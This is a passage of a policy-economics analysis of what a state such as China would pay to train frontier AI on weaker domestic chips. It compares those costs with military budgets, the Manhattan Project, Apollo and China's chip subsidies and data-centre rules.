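A rich state could afford a single run even at a much larger premium. The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* describes an Epoch AI simulation in which a run the size of GPT-4's cost about ten times as much on 2012 graphics cards as on modern hardware. At m = 10, the chips for the 5 × 10²⁶ run would cost about $12 billion. The tenfold figure comes only from a simulation, however, and a real cluster of such cards might be too large to keep working.

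### Buying the chips or paying for their wear

After 180 days the state still owns its chips. If they last four years, the run has used about 12 per cent of their life, so the run's share of the purchase price is about $700 million on Ascends and $140 million on GB300s. The ratio is still almost five to one, but the extra cost of this one model is about $560 million instead of $4.5 billion.

A state has to raise the full purchase price before it can start. The charge for wear is a more useful measure of what one model costs if the state will also use the chips for other work. A state that wanted a single model and had no other use for the cluster would have to count the whole purchase price as the cost of that model.

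Most published estimates of training costs count only the depreciation of the chips during a run or the cost of renting them. Cottier and colleagues added up depreciation and energy for the final training runs of 45 frontier models, then priced the same runs at cloud rental rates. The rental estimates were about twice as high on average. In 2024, they projected from the trend in costs that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

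Rent also depends on which chip the developer uses. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts FLOP into dollars by dividing the size of the run by the chip's useful speed to get chip-hours, then multiplying by the hourly rent. The paper's reference chip is the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections. At 25 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour, both within the paper's ranges, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $1.1 billion.

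This rent is about eight times the $140 million of wear on GB300s, because the H800 needs about four and a half times as many hours and the rent also has to cover the building, the electricity and the owner's profit. A comparison that mixes these methods can be badly wrong. For instance, comparing the $5.7 billion purchase of Ascends with the wear on GB300s would suggest a fortyfold premium.

### The experiments before the final run

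The final run uses only a small part of the compute that goes into a new model. Developers first train many smaller models to find out which designs and data work. They also use existing models to write training data, and train some models they never release. Cunningham estimates that the final run may take a fifth or less of a programme's compute.

Company accounts support this. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final runs with what three developers spent on compute for research and development:

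| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax published their compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax's share is the least certain, because about 40 per cent of its final-run spending went on one model, Hailuo 02, and Denain and Wu could only place that model's cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent.

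A state can run its experiments on the chips it buys for the final run, but the programme then takes longer. If the final run lasts 180 days and makes up a fifth of the work, the whole programme would occupy the same cluster for 900 days. To finish within a year, the state would need about 700,000 Ascends, costing $14 billion. A developer with GB300s would need about 71,000, costing $2.9 billion. If the final run is only a tenth of the work, as at OpenAI, the costs double to $28 billion and $5.7 billion. A programme for a model the size of Kimi K3 would be much cheaper. Cunningham thinks 50,000 to 100,000 Ascends could support one if they were available for much of a year. Those chips would cost $1 billion to $2 billion.

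A country that is behind might need fewer experiments, since it can copy what has worked. MiniMax's high share fits this idea, as Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai also trails the leaders, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu rightly consider three companies too few to settle the question. In a pause, a holdout state could copy everything the leaders published or leaked before they stopped. If it wanted to go further, it would have nobody to copy, so OpenAI's share would probably be the better guide.

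The premium may also be lower on experiments than on the final run, because many experiments fit on small groups of chips, while a final run needs one large cluster of identical chips. Cunningham suggests that China could run experiments and finished models on processors from Cambricon and other domestic companies, and reserve its large Ascend clusters for the main run. These companies' chips use different software and networks, so they would be hard to combine for a single training run, but China could still use them for much of the other work.

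### Compute's share of the total cost

A programme also has to pay its researchers, and they don't become five times as expensive because the chips are worse. If s is compute's share of the total cost on the best chips, then:

total multiplier = 1 + s(m − 1)

A programme that costs $10 billion on the best chips, including $6 billion for compute, has s = 0.6. At m = 5 the compute costs $30 billion and everything else still costs $4 billion, so the total is $34 billion, or 3.4 times the original.

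In 2024, Cottier and colleagues broke down the estimated cost of developing four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Hardware made up 47 to 67 per cent, research staff 29 to 49 per cent, and energy 2 to 6 per cent. If hardware and energy together count as compute, compute's share of the cost, s, was between 0.51 and 0.71. A fivefold premium would have multiplied the cost of such a project by 3.0 to 3.8.

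Anthropic's accounts give a newer figure, though for a whole company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, which implies spending of about $17 billion. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $8.95 billion of this, so s is about 0.53. The company's costs would roughly double at m = 3 and triple at m = 5.

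But a state would not have to pay for advertising or resellers' commissions, as Anthropic does. Figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) imply that Anthropic spent about $3 billion on partner fees and marketing in those six months. Without that spending, s would be between 0.60 and 0.65, and a fivefold premium would multiply the remaining costs by about 3.5.

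The share may have changed since then. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. Adding the operating loss puts the company's costs for the quarter at about $17.6 billion, more than in the first half of the year. The $5 billion of short-term compute suggests compute was a large part of the increase. As s approaches 1, the total multiplier approaches m.

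The formula also assumes that other costs stay the same. Older chips need more engineers to adapt the software, which raises the total a little. American research staff are expensive, partly because companies pay them in shares. A state with lower salaries would spend less overall, but compute would be a larger share of its costs, so s would be higher and the premium would raise the total by a larger percentage. For a purchase of chips alone, such as the one for the 5 × 10²⁶ run, s is 1 and the full premium applies.

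### The premium in years

A premium can also be expressed as time, because spending on frontier training has been growing so fast. If the cost of a frontier run grows by a factor of g each year, it takes ln m ÷ ln g years to grow by a factor of m. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a twofold premium equals about 0.8 years of growth, a threefold premium 1.3 years and a fivefold premium 1.8 years. So if the trend continued, a state that paid five times the going rate for a run would spend as much as developers with the best chips would spend on their own, larger runs less than two years later. With their range for the growth rate, 2.0 to 3.1, the fivefold premium equals 1.4 to 2.3 years.

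More recent figures cover company budgets instead of final runs, and they show different growth rates. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times its bill a year earlier. At that rate, a fivefold premium equals 1.2 years of spending growth. At OpenAI's threefold growth in 2026, it equals 1.5 years. But both budgets include the cost of serving customers. OpenAI's spending on research compute alone grew only 1.8-fold, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the premium equals 2.7 years of growth.

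A state that pays the full premium and can get the chips need not train its models later than the leaders, so these conversions do not measure how late its models would be. A state that spends only as much as the leaders gets a fifth of their compute at m = 5. Since the compute in frontier runs grows about fivefold a year, it could train the models that the leaders were training about one year earlier. This gap is shorter than 1.8 years because chips improve, which makes compute grow faster than spending. The gap would stay at about a year only if m stayed at 5. At m = 10 it would be about 1.4 years.

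In a pause, the leaders would no longer be moving ahead, so a state could make up for a small budget by training for longer. It could buy about 58,000 Ascends with the $1.2 billion that a developer would spend on GB300s for the 5 × 10²⁶ run. Those Ascends would take about 880 days to finish the run instead of 180, if the state could keep the cluster working that long.

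## The bill beside defence budgets and historical megaprojects

A government that wanted AI for strategic reasons would have to weigh it against ships, missiles and soldiers, so military spending is a natural comparison for these bills. Published estimates of China's military spending range from about $250 billion to $700 billion a year, depending on what analysts count and how they convert yuan into dollars.

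### How much China spends on its military

In March 2026 the Chinese government announced a defence budget of 1.91 trillion yuan for the year. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, converts this to $276.7 billion in *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*. Beijing says it spends only 1.5 per cent of GDP on its armed forces. According to The Strategist's *Despite a supposedly defensive policy, China’s military budget rises fast*, outside analysts don't believe this, and their own totals include items such as research that the armed forces don't pay for.

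CSIS lists other omissions, including parts of the space programme and some running costs of provincial bases. The People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under the same command as the army, had a separate central budget of $25.1 billion in 2025. But the official figure includes a few items that most countries fund outside their defence budgets, such as disaster relief.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), tries to count the same kinds of spending for every country, whichever ministry pays. In *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025*, it estimates that China spent $336 billion in 2025, or 1.7 per cent of GDP. CSIS quotes a similar figure, $341 billion, from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS). IISS also publishes a narrower baseline for the same year, which McGerty and Dewey (2026) give as $251.3 billion in *Global defence spending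 continues to grow amid geopolitical uncertainty*, about $90 billion less than the IISS figure CSIS quotes.

In 2025 the Pentagon said that China's real defence spending might be 32 to 63 per cent above the official budget, or $325 billion to $402 billion using CSIS's figure for that year's budget. Its earlier estimates were higher. The previous year's report had put the understatement at 40 to 90 per cent or more, according to the Heritage Foundation's *China's Defense Budget Is Bigger Than You Think*, and in 2002 the Pentagon thought that China might be spending four times what it announced.

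*Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024) calculates China's 2024 defence spending item by item. It adds about $101 billion to the official budget of $232 billion, mostly for pensions and family support, research, and the People's Armed Police. The total of $333 billion is close to the SIPRI and IISS estimates, but the agreement is not fully independent because the paper uses SIPRI's data to check some of its figures.

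After adjusting for Chinese prices, Fravel and colleagues estimated China's defence spending at $471 billion. A Chinese sergeant earns about $1,014 a month and an American sergeant about $2,730, so China gets more soldiers for its money than the market exchange rate suggests. But it gets less machinery and equipment. In the World Bank's 2017 price survey, equipment that cost a dollar in the United States cost 9.3 yuan in China, while a dollar was worth 6.8 yuan on the currency market. Fravel and colleagues attribute estimates near $700 billion partly to analysts who applied one economy-wide price adjustment to the whole budget, including equipment.

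AI chips are equipment, so dividing their cost by $471 billion would make them look more affordable than they are. Marking up the chip bill by the equipment rate would count some of the cost twice. Chinese equipment is expensive partly because domestic substitutes for foreign technology are expensive, and the premium m already includes that extra cost for chips.

| Measure of China's military spending | Year | $ billion |
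|---|---|---|
| Official budget | 2026 | 276.7 |
| SIPRI | 2025 | 336 |
| IISS, wider estimate | 2025 | 341 |
| Pentagon's range, applied to the official budget | 2025 | 325–402 |
| Fravel and colleagues, market exchange rate | 2024 | 333 |
| Fravel and colleagues, adjusted for Chinese prices | 2024 | 471 |

SIPRI's figure of $336 billion for Chinese military spending is the most convenient denominator, because SIPRI covers other countries in the same way. It also implies a Chinese GDP of about $19.8 trillion, give or take 3 per cent for rounding. China's military spending for 2026 will be higher. If its ratio to the official budget stays the same, the total will be about $377 billion, and the shares of military spending below will fall by about a tenth.

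### What share the bills would take

For China, the bills for the four targets, counting only the chips in the case of the run, come to:

| Target | Share of military spending, m = 3 | Share of military spending, m = 5 | Share of GDP, m = 3 | Share of GDP, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One final run | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| One-gigawatt cluster | 29% | 48% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Laboratory's compute for a year | 45% | 74% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
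| US cloud companies' spending for a year | 650% | 1,090% | 11% | 18% |

China could easily afford the run. At m = 5 the chips cost $5.8 billion, less than the $9.9 billion that the United States allocated in 2025 to a single class of nuclear-armed submarine. According to the German broadcaster DW, the Pentagon put the cost of the first six days of the 2026 Iran war at $11.3 billion, so the chips cost about as much as three days of that war. If the state wants to finish within a year, the experiments before the final run raise the total to between $14 billion and $28 billion, a noticeable but affordable 4 to 8 per cent of China's military spending.

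The cluster is much harder to fit into a defence budget. At m = 5 it costs $160 billion, nearly half of what China spends on its military in a year. Spread over a four-year life, the cost is $40 billion a year, or 12 per cent of annual military spending. A laboratory's compute would cost the equivalent of 74 per cent of that spending every year. The share would fall to 45 per cent if the premium on serving users were as low as measurements of text generation suggest, and to 37 per cent if the state matched only the research half of the laboratory's work.

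The money would be harder to find than even these shares suggest, because a government can't readily redirect soldiers' pay and pensions to chips. China told the United Nations that equipment made up 42.4 per cent of its military expenditure in 2024. If the share is the same in 2026, the official budget contains about $117 billion for equipment. Buying the cluster at m = 5 in one year would cost all of that plus another $43 billion.

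A government can redirect a budget increase more easily than existing spending. China's official defence budget rose by 7 per cent in 2026, or about 125 billion yuan ($18 billion). (CSIS's dollar figures imply an increase of $32 billion, but CSIS converted each year's budget at a different exchange rate.) The chips for the run at m = 5 would take about a third of the increase. If the budget kept growing by $18 billion a year and Beijing held all other defence spending at its 2025 level, the extra money would total $180 billion after four years, enough to pay for the cluster.

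The premium is only part of the bill. At m = 5, the same cluster would cost $32 billion on the best chips, or about 10 per cent of China's military spending, and the premium adds $128 billion, or 38 per cent. For the training run, the premium adds only 1.4 per cent.

### Other states

For most other countries even a single run is a serious expense. Using SIPRI's figures for 2025 and a premium of five, the shares of military spending are:

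| Country | Military spending, $ billion | Military spending as share of GDP | One final run | One-gigawatt cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 954 | 3.1% | 0.6% | 17% |
| China | 336 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 48% |
| Russia | 190 | 7.5% | 3.1% | 84% |
| India | 92.1 | 2.3% | 6.3% | 174% |
| Iran | 7.4 | 2.1% | 78% | 2,160% |

The United States can buy the best chips, so the table includes it only for scale. CSIS expects its defence spending to rise to nearly $1.09 trillion in the 2026 fiscal year. The Trump administration has asked for $1.54 trillion in 2027, though Congress had not approved it when CSIS wrote. The requested increase of about $450 billion is more than China's total military spending at market exchange rates.

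Russia and India could each pay for a run by delaying some weapons, but the cluster would cost Russia 6 per cent of GDP, on top of a war that already takes a fifth of government spending. For Iran, the run alone would cost about 1.6 per cent of GDP. SIPRI says official figures almost certainly understate Iran's military spending, because the state also pays for missiles and drones with oil revenue outside the budget. If the true total were twice the official figure, the run would still take almost 40 per cent of it.

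A premium of five is also optimistic for these countries, because none of them has a chip manufacturer like SMIC. At m = 10, the chips for the run would cost about $12 billion, or 6 per cent of Russia's military spending, 13 per cent of India's and about 160 per cent of Iran's. Cost alone could therefore stop a state like Iran from training a frontier model, even if it thought AI would be decisive. The bill is small beside existing spending only for a few large states.

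### How far a military budget can stretch

Governments can raise military spending quickly when they feel threatened. Germany spent 1.1 per cent of GDP on its armed forces in 2016 and 2.3 per cent in 2025, and has promised to reach 3.5 per cent by 2029. To pay for this, the government exempted most military spending from its borrowing limit. Germany still has to add 1.2 per cent of GDP to meet its promise. The same share of China's GDP would be about $238 billion a year, which would almost cover a leading laboratory's compute at m = 5.

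States spend even more on their militaries in wartime. Russia's military spending rose from 3.6 per cent of GDP in 2021 to over 7.3 per cent in 2025, according to McGerty and Dewey. The same rise as a share of China's GDP would be about $730 billion a year, as much as the four US cloud companies invest, before any premium for inferior chips. Ukraine spent 40 per cent of its GDP on its military in 2025, but it was fighting an invasion and received $52.2 billion from its partners to support its state budget.

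China has not done anything like this. Its military spending has risen by 62 per cent since 2016, but because the economy grew too, that spending has averaged 1.7 per cent of GDP. Beijing has room to spend more, though it is uncertain whether it would use that room for AI. So far it has chosen to keep the military's share steady through a trade war, a chip embargo and tension over Taiwan.

The money may also come from outside the military budget. Chinese companies pay for much of the country's AI computing themselves, and the state supports chipmaking through separate investment funds. Unlike a missile, a cluster can also earn back some of its cost by serving customers when it is not training. It is therefore in some ways fairer to compare the cost with the whole economy than with the defence budget.

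### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

People who want a national AI effort often compare it to the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) consider a US government project that pools private companies' chips and spends about the same share of GDP as those projects did at their peaks. They put the Manhattan Project's peak at 0.4 per cent of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in the 2025 US economy, and Apollo's at 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion.

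The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, gives a lower share for Apollo. Its report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009) puts the peak for both Apollo and the Manhattan Project at 0.4 per cent.

Much of the disagreement is about what to include. Berg and Ho count everything NASA spent, while Stine counts only Apollo, which received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in the 1966 fiscal year. Adding the rest of NASA raises Stine's figure from 0.4 to 0.6 per cent, which is still below Berg and Ho's 0.8. The remaining difference may come from the budget data, since the amount Congress approves for a year often differs from what an agency spends that year. NASA has also published two totals for the cost of Apollo, $19.4 billion and $25.4 billion, probably because some historians include later missions that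 reused Apollo spacecraft.

The Manhattan Project and Apollo look equal as shares of GDP, but as a share of federal spending the Manhattan Project peaked at 1 per cent and Apollo at 2.2 per cent. The Manhattan Project's share was smaller because the government was also paying for a world war.

About $79 billion a year is 0.4 per cent of China's GDP, and about $158 billion is 0.8 per cent. At m = 5, $79 billion would buy the chips for a Grok 4-sized run 13 times over. It would also pay for the gigawatt cluster at m = 2, but not at m = 3. With $158 billion, the state could pay for almost all of the cluster at m = 5, or for a leading laboratory's compute for a year at m = 3. At m = 5, the laboratory's compute would cost 1.3 per cent of GDP, a larger share than either project took on any of these measures.

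The laboratory looks even more expensive as a share of government spending. CSIS says the military accounts for 5.1 per cent of Chinese government expenditure, which implies a total of about $6.6 trillion. The laboratory's compute at m = 5 would take 3.8 per cent of that, compared with Apollo's 2.2 per cent of US federal spending. The American percentages exclude state and local spending, while China's probably includes local spending, so the real gap is wider.

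AI spending looks much larger in dollars than as a share of GDP. Stine puts the Manhattan Project at $22 billion and Apollo at $98 billion in 2008 prices. Prices have risen by roughly half since then, so the Manhattan Project would cost about $33 billion today and Apollo about $150 billion. A gigawatt data centre on the best chips costs about as much as the Manhattan Project, and the same training power on older chips at m = 5 costs slightly more than Apollo. But China's economy today is many times larger than the American economy of 1945, so the same sum is a much smaller burden. Share of GDP is therefore the better guide to how much a project would strain the country.

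A state that wants one frontier model needs far less commitment than the Manhattan Project required. US energy research is a more useful comparison. After the oil crises of the 1970s the US government funded research into new energy technology, from nuclear power to synthetic fuel. By 2008 it had spent $118 billion in that year's prices, more than on Apollo, but the spending was spread over 35 years and reached only 0.1 per cent of GDP in the peak year. In China 0.1 per cent of GDP is about $20 billion, enough to buy the chips for the run at m = 5 three times over, or to cover the lower estimate for the whole AI programme, including experiments.

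China's own atomic bomb is a closer precedent than either American project, because China built it while poor and without the help it had counted on. It tested its first bomb in October 1964, a few years after a catastrophic famine and the withdrawal of Soviet advisers. Recorded spending as a share of GDP would be a poor measure of what the country gave up, because the government set prices and wages and could assign scientists and builders to the work.

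### An Apollo-sized project on older chips

Berg and Ho also estimated how large a training run this money would buy. They started from the H100, which performs about 22 billion operations a second per dollar of its price, and assumed that computing power per dollar would grow by 30 per cent a year. They also assumed that the government would spend $244 billion a year for three years, 80 per cent of it on hardware. At 40 per cent utilisation and in an 8-bit number format, a 100-day run would reach 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A second method, based on Nvidia's projected sales, gave 3 × 10²⁹. They settled on about 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, roughly 500 times the largest run known when they wrote.

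For China, the first method gives a budget of $158 billion instead of $244 billion, based on an Apollo-sized share of Chinese GDP. This reduces the run to about 7.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP on the best chips. Dividing by the cost multiplier m gives 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP at m = 3 and 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP at m = 5. Even at m = 5, the run would be about 30 times the size of Grok 4's.

That result assumes that older chips improve as fast as the best ones, so m stays at five for three years. It also assumes that China can get enough chips. At the training speed in Cunningham's model, finishing a run of 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days would take about 16 million Ascend 950DTs. At this scale, the number of chips needed becomes a more serious problem than their price.

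### Why the comparison can mislead

The 0.4 and 0.8 per cent figures are short-lived peaks. The Manhattan Project ran for five fiscal years. Apollo ran for 14, and its spending in 1966 was more than twice its yearly average. Stine notes that funding for both rose and then fell rapidly. A state that wanted to keep up with a leading laboratory would have no end point comparable to the Moon landing, after which it could stop.

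The bill would probably grow. If a state at m = 5 bought new chips for each run and its costs grew 2.4-fold a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues found, the bill would rise from $5.8 billion to $14 billion after one year, $33 billion after two, $80 billion after three and $192 billion after four. China would reach the Manhattan Project's share of GDP in three years and pass Apollo's in the fourth. In a pause, China could stop after the first run, when the bill would equal 1.7 per cent of its military spending.

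The bomb and the Moon landing also had unusually clear aims. Stine contrasts them with the energy programme, which was supposed to make energy cleaner, cheaper and less dependent on imports all at once, and to sell its results to private buyers. Training one model of a given size is a clear aim, but keeping pace with the American AI industry is much vaguer, and a finance ministry could reasonably ask when it would end.

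Comparisons with the Manhattan Project and Apollo also suffer from survivorship bias. Both are famous because they worked, and a list of only famous successes suggests that governments always carry expensive technology through. The US government's Synthetic Fuels Corporation is a counterexample. Congress set it up in 1980 to support large projects that private industry considered too risky, and it ended in 1986. By then oil prices had fallen, the Reagan administration had little enthusiasm for it, and it had environmental and administrative problems.

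This case is a closer parallel to older-node chips than the bomb is. A government paid for a costly domestic substitute while the original was scarce, then lost interest when the original became cheap. If the United States let China buy as many Nvidia chips as it wanted, Beijing would face a similar choice about Huawei's chips. But under a pause, the coalition would be trying to keep the better product off the market for good, so this reason for giving up the substitute would be weaker.

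The Manhattan Project suggests that a government at war will keep paying for a project it has begun, but it is much weaker evidence that a government at peace would begin one if it knew the full price. The project's own accounts show an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944 and a cost of $2.2 billion by 1946. That fifteenfold increase is more than even a tenfold premium would cause, but nobody asked the government to approve that much at the start. Congressional leaders gave the War Department something close to a blank cheque in February 1944, when the project was well under way and they knew almost nothing about it.

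### The moving American benchmark

Berg and Ho noted in July 2025 that $244 billion a year was roughly what US companies would soon spend on Nvidia's AI hardware anyway, if sales kept growing. The companies have since spent well beyond that. The four largest cloud companies' $730 billion for 2026 is about 2.4 per cent of US GDP, six times the Manhattan Project's peak share and three times the higher estimate for Apollo. If only half of that money were for AI, the share would still be 1.2 per cent. These companies are spending it in peacetime because they expect to make a profit.

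A Chinese programme on the scale of Apollo would be very large by historical standards but would still leave the country far behind. At m = 3, its $158 billion would buy what $53 billion buys on the best chips, or about 7 per cent of what the American companies spend. Their spending equals 2.4 per cent of US GDP. If China spent the same share of its own GDP, about $470 billion, it would get 21 per cent of what the American companies get at m = 3 and 13 per cent at m = 5.

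To match them completely at m = 3, China would need to spend $2.2 trillion a year, or about 11 per cent of its GDP. That is a third of all government spending and, as a share of GDP, well above Russia's wartime military spending. Even without the premium, at m = 1, the bill would be 3.7 per cent of GDP, more than twice what China spends on its armed forces.

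## What China already pays to use domestic chips

China already bears extra costs to make and use its own chips. The state puts money into chipmakers through investment funds, and it restricts which chips companies may buy, which makes their computing more expensive. These choices are evidence of how much extra cost Beijing will accept, a kind of evidence economists call revealed preference.

What a buyer pays for domestic chips doesn't show what premium it would choose to accept unless it had an alternative. The best evidence therefore comes from Nvidia chips that the US government would let China buy but the Chinese government refuses. The premium China accepts by refusing them is the extra cost of domestic chips over those Nvidia chips, which may be much weaker than the world's best.

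### The Big Fund

The best-known source of state money for chips is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first phase in 2014 and about 204 billion in its second in 2019. The third phase, set up on 24 May 2024, has 344 billion yuan, according to TechNode (2024). The three phases total about 687 billion yuan, or $101 billion at the 2026 exchange rate of about 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

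The finance ministry is the largest investor in the third phase, but it holds only 17 per cent. The Star's *China sets up third fund with US$47.5bil to boost semiconductor sector* (2024) puts its contribution at 60 billion yuan. The investment arm of the state-owned China Development Bank holds another 10.5 per cent. The other 17 investors include five of China's biggest banks and, according to Fortune (2024), investment firms linked to local governments.

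The fund mostly buys shares instead of giving grants. The chipmaker does not have to repay the money, and the fund shares in any later profit or loss. TrendForce describes the aim as using public money to attract private capital.

Local governments invest in the same way. The city of Hefei backed ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which now makes high-bandwidth memory for Huawei. City News Service's *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash* says the city's investment company started with 10 million yuan in 2016, when CXMT had no products or customers. Ten years later CXMT raised $8.6 billion on the Shanghai stock exchange. State-owned companies are now setting up similar funds. The insurer China Life plans one worth $737 million, according to Feng's *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (2026).

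The Big Fund's first phase invested mainly in factories, including those of SMIC and Yangtze Memory. In June 2026 the fund became SMIC's third-largest shareholder (Cao, 2026, *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). SMIC makes the processors in Huawei's Ascend chips, so the fund has helped pay for the capacity that a Chinese training programme would use.

The fund is small beside most of the four targets. If the state spent all $101 billion on computing instead of factories, the money would cover:

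| Target | At m = 3 | At m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for final runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 runs | 17 runs |
| One-gigawatt cluster | all of it | 63% |
| A leading laboratory's compute | 8 months | 5 months |
| Capital spending of the four largest US cloud companies | 17 days | 10 days |

Spread over the twelve years since 2014, the capital comes to about $8 billion a year, or 3 per cent of a leading laboratory's yearly compute bill at m = 5. Private and local investors also contribute. If they added three yuan for each yuan from the fund, for instance, the twelve-year total would be about $400 billion, which would pay that bill for less than two years.

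The fund's capital also differs from its cost, because the state owns valuable shares if a chipmaker succeeds and may even make a profit. The extra cost is the return the state gives up by investing in chips instead of something safer or more profitable. If the whole 687 billion yuan earned five percentage points a year less than a private investor would demand, the cost would be about 34 billion yuan, or $5 billion, a year. The actual shortfall is unknown, and much of the money supports ordinary chips for cars and appliances, so the Big Fund can't be used to estimate the premium on AI computing.

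### Corruption and failed factories

Some of the money bought nothing useful. In 2022 China's anti-corruption authorities put the fund's general manager, Ding Wenwu, under investigation, along with managers at the firm that invested its money. Caixin Global (2024) describes the third phase as a reset after these probes. Tsinghua Unigroup, the state-backed group behind Yangtze Memory, defaulted on its bonds in 2020 and went through a court-supervised restructuring.

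Hongxin Semiconductor in Wuhan planned to spend about 128 billion yuan on advanced factories and hired a former TSMC executive to run the company, but it ran out of money in 2020 without producing a commercial chip. Its public backer was a district government, not the Big Fund, but the case shows the weakness of asking local officials to judge chip projects. A national programme based on older chips would probably waste some money in the same way. The premium m excludes this waste because it covers only the chips a buyer receives.

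Beijing still created the fund's largest phase after the scandals, which is good evidence that it will keep paying for a chip industry despite expensive failures. It is weaker evidence that Beijing would do the same for frontier AI, because the fund began eight years before ChatGPT's release and Beijing wanted its own chips for many other reasons.

### Reported subsidy packages

On 12 December 2025, Bloomberg reported that officials were considering a larger package of subsidies and other financing for chipmakers, worth 200 billion to 500 billion yuan ($28 billion to $70 billion). Financial Express' *China prepares $70 bn in chip sector incentives* (2025), a version of that report, says officials were still working out the amounts and which companies would benefit. Asianet Newsable adds that the money would come on top of existing support. None of these reports shows that Beijing adopted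 the package, so it should not count as money China has paid.

An earlier report gives reason for doubt. In December 2022, Reuters described an even larger package of more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion) over five years (*China readying $143 billion package for its chip firms*, carried by The Business Standard). The plan was supposed to start in the first quarter of 2023, but China did not publicly announce anything that size during the quarter.

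OODA Loop's *China readying $143 billion package for its chip firms* (2022) says that most of the money in the 2022 plan would go on a 20 per cent subsidy for Chinese firms that bought domestic chipmaking equipment. A factory that gets a fifth of the price back can pay up to 1.25 times the price of an equally good foreign machine without losing money. If that subsidy was large enough to change what factories bought, the government expected a premium of roughly 25 per cent on equipment, far below the two- to fivefold premium on AI training.

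### The $295 billion data-centre plan

*China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (Bloomberg Law, June 2026) reports that China is preparing to spend around 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main economic planning agency, is drafting the plan with other agencies, and state companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites.

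China's 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) AI buildout would have to get at least 80 per cent of its technology from domestic suppliers, according to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*. The money would come mainly from very long-term government bonds and state investment funds. The figure excludes spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Power infrastructure would bring the total to at least 5 trillion yuan.

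Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, argues in *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) that none of this is new. Officials gave the same figure in January 2025, when they published guidelines on data infrastructure, and presented 2 trillion yuan as the total investment the buildout would generate over five years. Trivium also calls the sum "peanuts", because it comes to about $60 billion a year, while the biggest US cloud companies planned to invest $760 billion in 2026.

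Trivium is probably right about the number. A forecast of total investment can include money that companies would have spent anyway, so it is weak evidence of the state's willingness to pay. However, the objection does not apply to the 80 per cent requirement, which is the part of the plan that would impose a premium.

The size of that premium depends on what the data centres are used for. Suppose 70 per cent of the $59 billion a year went on computing equipment, and 80 per cent of that on domestic chips. At m = 1.5, the $41 billion of equipment would provide as much computing as $30 billion spent on Nvidia's best chips. The equivalent would be $19 billion at m = 3 and $15 billion at m = 5. China would therefore lose between $11 billion and $26 billion a year to the weaker chips. The lower figure is more realistic, because a network meant to serve the whole economy would mostly run finished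 models, where the premium is smaller. The calculation also assumes China could otherwise buy Nvidia's best chips, which it can't.

### Rules on what data centres may buy

China already has similar rules. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* reports that since August 2025 data centres have had to buy at least half their chips from domestic suppliers. In November 2025 the government barred foreign AI chips from state-funded projects. It reportedly told projects less than 30 per cent complete to remove any Nvidia, AMD or Intel parts they had installed.

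If d is the share of spending that must go to domestic chips, the average cost of computing rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − d + d/m). For the three rules, this gives:

| Domestic share of spending | m = 1.5 | m = 3 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The full ban on foreign chips applies to state-funded projects, while the weaker 50 per cent rule applies to data centres in general. Beijing therefore accepts more of the cost where it controls the budget. But companies are unlikely to train their leading models at state-funded sites, so the ban does not show that Beijing would accept m = 5 for frontier training.

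Several provinces have also reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use domestic chips. At 8 US cents a kilowatt-hour, an Ascend 950DT that draws a third as much power as a GB300 uses about $1,900 of electricity over four years. Halving the electricity price saves about $900, less than 5 per cent of the chip's assumed price of $20,000. For training, the discount would lower the premium only from 3.8–4.8 to about 3.7–4.6, which gives a company that prefers Nvidia for training little reason to switch.

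### Refusing the H20, rationing the H200

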